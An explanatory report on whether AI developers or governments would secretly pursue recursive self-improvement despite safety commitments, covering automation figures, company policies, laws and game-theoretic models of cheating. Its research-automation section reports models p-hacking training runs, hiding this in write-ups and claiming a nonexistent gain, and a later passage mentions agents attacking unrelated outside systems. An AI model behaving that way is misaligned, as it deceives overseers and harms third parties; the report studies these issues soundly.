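# Would secret AI programmes pursue recursive self-improvement despite safety commitments?

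## What the question asks, and where self-improving AI stands

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained speculative for decades, but by 2026 some of the largest AI companies had made RSI a working goal, while warning that it could lead to humans losing control of AI systems.

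Promises of restraint have accompanied the pursuit of self-improving AI. The term "safety commitment" covers any public promise, policy, law or treaty that limits how a company or government develops AI. The worry is that a company or government bound by such a commitment might continue the restricted work in secret. Judging how likely this is, and whether outsiders would notice, takes care because much of what people fear is happening in secret also happens openly.

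### How the loop works

Improving an AI model is a cycle. A researcher proposes an idea, such as a change to the way the model learns. An engineer writes the code and runs an experiment, usually on a small model, because training a large one takes a lot of compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI). Someone then judges whether the gain is real and whether it will hold in a full-size model. Ideas that pass go into the training of the next large model. In recursive self-improvement, AI does all of these jobs, and each new model is better at them than the last.

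The slowest step limits how fast the cycle can run, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI made 80% of the work instantaneous and left the other 20% unchanged, the whole cycle would run only five times faster. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company once Claude was producing much more code.

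AI can take part in this cycle to different degrees. In AI assistance, a person does the research and uses a chatbot as a tool, for example to write a snippet of code. In AI R&D automation, AI does part of the research and engineering while humans direct it. In full RSI, AI designs and trains its successor without humans choosing the directions or judging the results.

Writers use RSI and related terms differently, so two people can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it is "doing RSI". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, equates RSI with automating AI research using agents,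 which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic reserves the term RSI for a system that can develop its own successor entirely on its own, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet".

### How much of the loop AI does now

AI has gone furthest in coding. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. If anything, this undercounts Claude's lines, because Anthropic's attribution method misses some of its work. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, though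 Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. These figures don't cover who decided what the code should do.

AI has improved almost as quickly at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models with each other and with the human is more informative.

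OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives figures closer to everyday research. It estimates that in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not all of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Estimated success rates also vary widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs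 finished models for users.

Proposing ideas and judging results are harder to hand over to AI, and the best outside evidence on this comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Their work was compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do all the work from the first idea to the final analysis.

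OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% under more generous scoring. But its method made training much slower, and the improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a technique that did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did.

How the models failed matters as much as their scores. Both reran near-identical training runs until chance produced a better-looking number, and their write-ups hid this or barely mentioned it, so a human would have had to check everything. Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, still fell short of the original result, so carrying out a known idea was also part of the difficulty. This is one test built around one paper, and Owen and Bye expect scores to rise. Still, the two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's post had similar results.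 In each, agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

A result from Anthropic points in the other direction. In April 2026 it gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of cumulative work and about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A clear target cannot fully explain the difference between the two results, because Epoch AI's test also gave the models a score to improve. Epoch AI's models may have started from a baseline that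 earlier researchers had already worked hard to raise.

The evidence is also mixed on the smaller, everyday judgements in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models for a better next step. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April. Another Claude model did the judging, and the sample favoured the models because it contained only human mistakes. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

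The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a rather vague prompt. This is part of the final step, training a successor, but it isn't self-improvement because Luna is smaller than Sol. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), people at the company still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that the company's agents produced. That measure calls for a little caution, since a decision that redirects a month of work can fit in one line.

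Together, these developments amount to advanced automation of AI R&D that is still some distance short of full RSI, though the gap is shrinking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's AI R&D that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that, by this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the underlying ratings come from Claude itself. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and its researchers credited those ideas to humans, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. METR, an independent evaluator, judged in November that AI assistance was probably the main reason for faster progress at Anthropic.

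What happens next depends largely on research judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental (make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it) and that AI already excels at this, so development would keep accelerating even if Claude never became good at choosing problems. The opposing view is that the work still left to humans matters most, and that progress will level off once everything else takes little effort. Toner and colleagues found experts split between these views, and warned that new data may not settle the matter because each side interprets the same data using different assumptions about how research works. Measurement is also getting more difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

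### A race in the open

None of the companies' figures came from a leak. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) treats the pursuit of recursive self-improvement as common among AI companies.

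OpenAI and Anthropic are also open about their misgivings. In its September report, OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This does not rule out automating AI R&D under human direction.

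Working towards recursive self-improvement is neither secret nor, in itself, a breach of any commitment. A job advert for engineers to automate research, or a leaked message about agents training models, shows a company doing what it has already said it does. Showing a breach requires identifying a specific commitment and conduct that it forbids, and company safety policies differ considerably in what they forbid.

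### Three kinds of secrecy

Undisclosed internal work is development inside a known company that the public does not hear about, whether or not it breaks a promise. For example, a company might finish a model in March, let its researchers use it until August to design the next one, and announce neither the model nor its use. This breaks no promise if the company never agreed to report internal use. Some of this work is routine. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. A member of the OpenAI team, quoted in the *Research acceleration* post on the forum LessWrong, said that by default only a few leading labs would see recursive self-improvement happen. The workshop participants thought it possible for an enormous acceleration to happen this way, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were used outside the company.

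A classified programme is government work that the law keeps secret. For example, a defence ministry might fund a closed laboratory where AI agents improve models for codebreaking, under a budget line that shows only a total. If the state has signed no agreement on AI development, the programme breaks no commitment, even if it is completely secret.

A covert breach is secret work that violates a commitment in force. For example, three companies might agree to stop training larger models for a year. One of them might then rent chips through a subsidiary, keep training larger models, and tell inspectors that the chips are serving customers.

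A laboratory can move from one category to another without changing its work. If a government signed a treaty banning recursive self-improvement, its existing classified programme would become a covert breach if it continued. Work done openly can also break a commitment, as when a company announces research it had pledged not to do.

### Four questions for an assessor

An accusation of secret recursive self-improvement contains several claims that need different evidence, and confirming one does little to settle the others.

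1. **Is the actor doing it?** For OpenAI and Anthropic, their own publications answer this. For a government, or a company that publishes little, it may be the hardest question of all.
2. **How far has it got?** The share of code that AI writes is a weak guide. An assessor needs to know who chooses the research directions and who judges the results, and those are the things that outsiders see least.
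3. **Does it break a promise?** This depends on the exact words of a commitment, on whom it binds, and on whether it was in force when the work took place.
4. **Is it hidden, and from whom?** A company might brief a regulator and tell the public nothing. It might also publish a great deal about its agents and leave out the one training run that its promise covers.

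## What the safety commitments forbid, whom they bind and how they have changed

No company policy, law or treaty known to be in force in December 2026 bans AI-built AI outright. The commitments that deal with it are conditional. A company names a threshold, such as a doubling in the speed of progress, and promises that once its models cross it, the company will tighten security, publish an analysis or, in OpenAI's case, stop. The company itself usually decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

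### What three leading companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets a threshold for automated R&D that the company can cross in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year, which is a steep requirement because progress compounds. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both compute and efficiency, a 9-fold gain in effective scale, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

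Anthropic reworded the threshold in July to clarify that it is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed sharply without them. AI would be making a dramatic difference in that case, but Anthropic's aim is to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to have several measures in place by then, including central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for security threats and misconduct by insiders. Its promises to delay development are in an appendix and depend on its rivals' progress and safety. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close to such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their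 standard and delay if necessary. Neither promise applies if one serious rival is close behind and careless about safety.

The policy covers models that only Anthropic's staff use. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which must include any internal model that the company has judged to pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At a minimum, that means any model doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic makes such a judgement between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Hiding such a model would be a clear breach, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the judgement.

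OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. It reaches "Critical" when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 time and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI has promised to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is the closest thing to a ban in any of the three companies' policies, but it still allows a lot of acceleration, since a lab moving at four times its 2024 pace would not meet the speed test.

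OpenAI's framework covers important agents that the company deploys only internally. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, stay more protective than the rival and say publicly what it is doing, so lowering safeguards in secret would breach the framework.

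Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework with a similar structure. The September 2025 version sets one threshold for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost. It also extended the company's safety reviews to large internal deployments. Google DeepMind has warned that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar. This exception is looser than OpenAI's because it has no test and doesn't require the company to announce anything.

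All three companies signed a further pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they choose themselves. Nobody enforces the pledge. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with it, because the company now says it cannot unilaterally commit to following its own safety recommendations for the industry.

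### The White House Accord and two laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The first layer applies from training onward, so it covers even models that the public never sees. But none of the layers limits how much of the research may be done by AI.

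The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The companies gave up little by signing, because they had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A company that kept an auditor away from one project would be breaking its word, but no regulator could fine it under the accord.

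Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act's main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using its models internally, such as a model evading human oversight. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework.

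A million-dollar penalty is trivial to these companies, so the act's force comes mainly from making a hidden breach a legal matter. The act does not specify what a company's framework must forbid. A company may weaken its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep the legally binding document separate from its better-known promises, as Anthropic does by handling SB 53 in a compliance framework distinct from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

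The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission can fine those that fail to. The act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it is disputed how far its duties cover models that a company uses only internally. More importantly for secret programmes, the act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. This exemption no longer covers a system if a contractor later sells it to civilian customers.

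| Commitment | Limit on AI-built AI | Covers internal use? | Who enforces it | Main exception | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals | Yes, for models it judges significantly riskier | Its executives and board; outsiders review | A careless rival close behind | Omitting a fully autonomous research model from a Risk Report |
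| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Halt at "Critical" until it specifies safeguards | Yes, for important agents | Its leadership, with board oversight | A rival without comparable safeguards | Lowering safeguards without announcing it |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Safety review at two thresholds | Yes, for large deployments | Google | Other developers not adopting similar rules | A large internal deployment without a review |
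| Seoul pledge (2024) | No development if risk stays above the company's threshold | Yes | Nobody | Companies choose the thresholds | Developing a model past the threshold anyway |
| White House Accord (2026) | None | Yes, from training onwards | Nobody | Voluntary | Hiding a project from the auditor |
| SB 53 (2026) | None | Yes | California's attorney general | Lawful federal government activity | A false statement about internal risks |
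| EU AI Act | None | Disputed | European Commission | Military, defence and national security | Ignoring a systemic risk in a marketed model |

A company that secretly broke a safety commitment would currently be most likely to do so by falsely reporting, or failing to report, work it was otherwise free to do. Secret training runs that break a commitment would be rarer, because few commitments forbid them.

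### What binds governments' classified work

No public rule stops a state from using AI to build more capable AI in a classified programme. The European exemption leaves national security to the member states. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, excludes national defence and lets its parties exempt national security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

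Some rules bind armed forces, but they concern the use of AI, not its development. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. More recently, the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would help after an accident but would not limit either side's research. A government might also have classified internal rules, but outsiders could not check them, and they would not be commitments in the sense used here because they would not be public.

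### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is the best test so far of what effect one of these thresholds has when a company reaches it. On 2 November, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in this filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-driven acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on how its existing models had performed.

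One day before that second filing, Anthropic wrote in the safety document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, known as a system card, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The policy allows for this because a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it.

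But the difference affected what Anthropic then had to do. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic had just concluded that its newest released model did not cross it. The promise to delay while in the lead can apply when such a model is only imminent, but it also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That would be hard to show with OpenAI publishing its own figures on automated research. On a literal reading, Anthropic could announce that it had crossed its most important threshold and continue training without breaking its policy.

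Anthropic then slowed down a little anyway. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that the industry needed to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company), then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October share prospectus to mean that it would not pace itself alone in any other respect.

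Anthropic went somewhat further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the period.

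Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Staff moved to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues in the company's internal systems.

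The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI R&D paused as soon as possible, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay advances in AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks that this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so most of the lost time is made up later. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming acceleration, postponing full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60-to-90-day version in law, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these estimates are medians of very wide distributions.

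Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He is measuring it against the race between the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure six weeks is a real sacrifice, though it can still do almost nothing to postpone danger. Häggström, who wants development to stop, calculates that 14 days for each of six more generations of Claude adds up to 84 days.

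If Anthropic started using a new model for capabilities research on day ten, it would break its chief executive's public promise but not its safety policy. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, written in July, as the current policy. No one has tested whether California's ban on misleading statements would cover such a case.

Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach. They would need to know the day training ended, which can be unclear because companies keep refining models after the main run. They would have to agree that the model "advances the frontier". They would also have to sort research by its purpose, which is difficult because a technique that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable. Firmer rules may follow, since Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans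 AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### How promises have changed

Three well-known revisions show what tends to happen when a promise becomes inconvenient.

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses of its models in its usage policies, but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer and easier to apply. After the news site The Intercept noticed the deletion, a spokesperson added that some national-security uses fitted the company's mission, such as cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency.

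In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the entire list of applications that it had said in 2018 it would not pursue. The list included "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. In a post published the same day, two Google executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in developing the technology.

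In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that rule and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that developers faced a collective action problem, because if one paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

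Of the three revisions, Anthropic's matters most for self-improvement. The old policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models past that threshold without the required safeguards. The two policies define the threshold differently, so the November decision might not have met the older definition. A footnote in the old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Even so, Anthropic used to need a reason to continue past the threshold, whereas since February it has had to stop only in particular circumstances.

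The companies were open about these changes to different degrees. Anthropic announced and explained its rewrite, and it keeps every old version online. Google published a post about its new principles. OpenAI posted the new text, but it took a journalist to notice what was missing. In all three cases, anyone could have compared the old and new wording, whereas a secret breach would leave no public change to check.

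The known record suggests, but does not establish, that companies rewrite their promises openly more often than they break them in secret. Anthropic's policy alone went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Known quiet failures are fewer and mostly small. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the policy's first year, including finishing a round of tests three days late and running tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company disclosed these itself, in the same update that relaxed the testing interval from three months to six. More seriously, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that share. This was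 a broken promise about resources, not hidden development.

The comparison is skewed because open rewrites always enter the record, while secret breaches enter it only when someone finds them. If outsiders discover one secret breach in ten, then ten rewrites and ten secret breaches would produce a record of about ten rewrites and one exposed breach. The count can show that rewriting is common, but showing that secret breaches are rare also requires a separate estimate of the detection probability, the chance that such a breach comes to light within a stated time.

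A better argument for the claim is that a company has little need to violate its own policy in secret if its board can vote to change it. Changing the policy draws some criticism, while being caught lying could drive away staff and customers and, under SB 53, lead to a court case. This reasoning is fairly strong for voluntary policies, but it applies only if the company can rewrite the rule. No company can amend a statute on its own, and no government can quietly change a treaty signed with a rival. If the speed limit that Amodei proposes became law, a company that found it intolerable could lobby against it, obey it or break it in secret. The record of revised policies is almost no evidence of which it would choose.

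## When continuing in secret would pay

If the leading AI companies, or the United States and China, agreed to a pause whose terms none of them could change alone, each would have a reason to cheat. Anthropic has written that in such a pause "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues while the others stop could take the lead.

Recursive self-improvement could make that incentive unusually large. In most industries, a firm that works for six months while its competitors pause ends up six months ahead. If AI does much of the research, the same six months also produce better AI researchers, so the lead may keep growing after everyone else resumes. A secret programme would not have to run for long to change who is ahead, because leads are already short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis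 and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Rivals would also find it hard to check on each other. Anthropic notes that training runs use general-purpose inputs and are far easier to hide than missile silos. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

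Suspicion alone can start a race, even if neither side wants to win one. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself threaten others, who respond in kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the problem is especially bad when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. AI research is an extreme case, since the same chips can be used to defend a country's networks or to train a more capable model. Two governments might each run a secret programme purely as insurance against the other's.

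### What rivals know about each other

The best-known model of an AI race suggests that racers would not behave better if they could see each other's progress.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

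Armstrong and colleagues modelled competing teams and solved for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give these results:

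- If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is one in three.
- If both teams know both capabilities, it is about 42%.

Private capabilities can be safer than public ones because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong team skimps on safety if it sees a rival close behind. But public information can be safer when there is less enmity between teams and skimping on safety gives a large advantage.

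Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck by adding a "decisiveness" parameter, m, which sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. They found that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. States that discover they are far apart compete less, whereas states that discover they are nearly level cut back sharply on safety, and in a very decisive race the second effect is larger. In their main example, private information becomes safer when m rises above about 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 (a tenth of what it would give up by taking full precautions) wins about 65% of the time.

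Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States built missiles rapidly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers chose this case to fit their model, so it doesn't test the model.

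Self-improving AI could plausibly make a race more decisive, because a small lead would compound. If so, publishing each side's progress might make both more reckless. But knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it is keeping a promise, and neither model includes a promise that either side could break. An inspector could in principle confirm that a rival had stopped training without revealing how capable its latest AI system was.

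### A condition for cheating

A simple inequality brings in the chance of getting caught. Continuing in secret pays if

(1 − d)(wV − rL) > dS

where:

- d is the detection probability;
- V is the value of winning the lead, and w is how much cheating adds to the chance of winning it;
- L is the cost of losing control of the AI, and r is how much cheating adds to the chance of that;
- S is the penalty if caught.

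The left side is the expected gain from going undetected, and the right side is the expected penalty. This assumes that discovery comes early enough to stop the project, so an actor who gets caught neither gains the lead nor faces the added danger.

With the invented values V = 100, w = 0.3, r = 0.02, L = 500 and S = 50, undetected cheating is worth wV − rL = 30 − 10 = 20. The break-even value of d is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 0.29, and cheating is worthwhile only if d is lower. In the table, one number changes at a time.

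| Change to the invented example | Value of undetected cheating | Cheating pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.29 |
| Penalty doubles (S = 100) | 20 | 0.17 |
| Lead is worth twice as much (V = 200) | 50 | 0.50 |
| Cheating helps half as much (w = 0.15) | 5 | 0.09 |
| No added danger (r = 0) | 30 | 0.38 |
| Three times the added danger (r = 0.06) | 0 | Never |

Raising r from 2% to 6% has a larger effect than doubling the penalty, because it removes the motive to cheat even if detection is impossible. But nobody can measure r. Two directors of the same company could look at the same safety tests, choose 2% and 6%, and reach opposite conclusions. Other things being equal, the actor with the lowest estimate of the danger is the most tempted to cheat, and that actor may well have underestimated it.

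The detection probability also depends on how long the programme runs. If outsiders have a 3% chance of discovering it each month (another invented figure), the cumulative probability passes 29% within a year and reaches about 52% after two. A short programme is therefore much more attractive than a long one, and faster AI research would let a cheater achieve more in a short time.

Abraham and colleagues derived a similar condition for two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human cognitive work. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. Coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and acceleration by either country imposes a cost c on both. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still comes first with probability x. Acceleration is the better choice whatever the other country does if

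(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

This condition is the comparison between wV and rL, without detection. When it holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by accelerating, though both would prefer mutual restraint. When c is larger than the left side of the condition, mutual restraint is also stable.

In a version with repeated rounds, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint if each country can detect the other's cheating. This is easiest while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because each country still has many rounds of ordinary benefits to lose. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, so a pause might hold for years and then come under the most strain when it is most important.

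### If the rival might be cheating too

The most important factor missing from the inequality is what an actor believes about its rival. A government that expects the other side to cheat also expects to fall behind, rather than stay level, if it doesn't cheat itself, so V goes up. It may also think that the rival's programme already endangers everyone and that its own adds little to the danger, so r goes down.

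In the invented example, doubling V and halving r raises the break-even detection probability from 0.29 to 0.52. After the same two changes, the actor that started with r = 0.06, for which cheating was never worthwhile, cheats whenever d is below about 0.47.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect more carefully. It models two states that can race or pause on the way to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if both states think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Trust matters a great deal, because a state that expects its rival to race will pause only if it thinks losing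 control is about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

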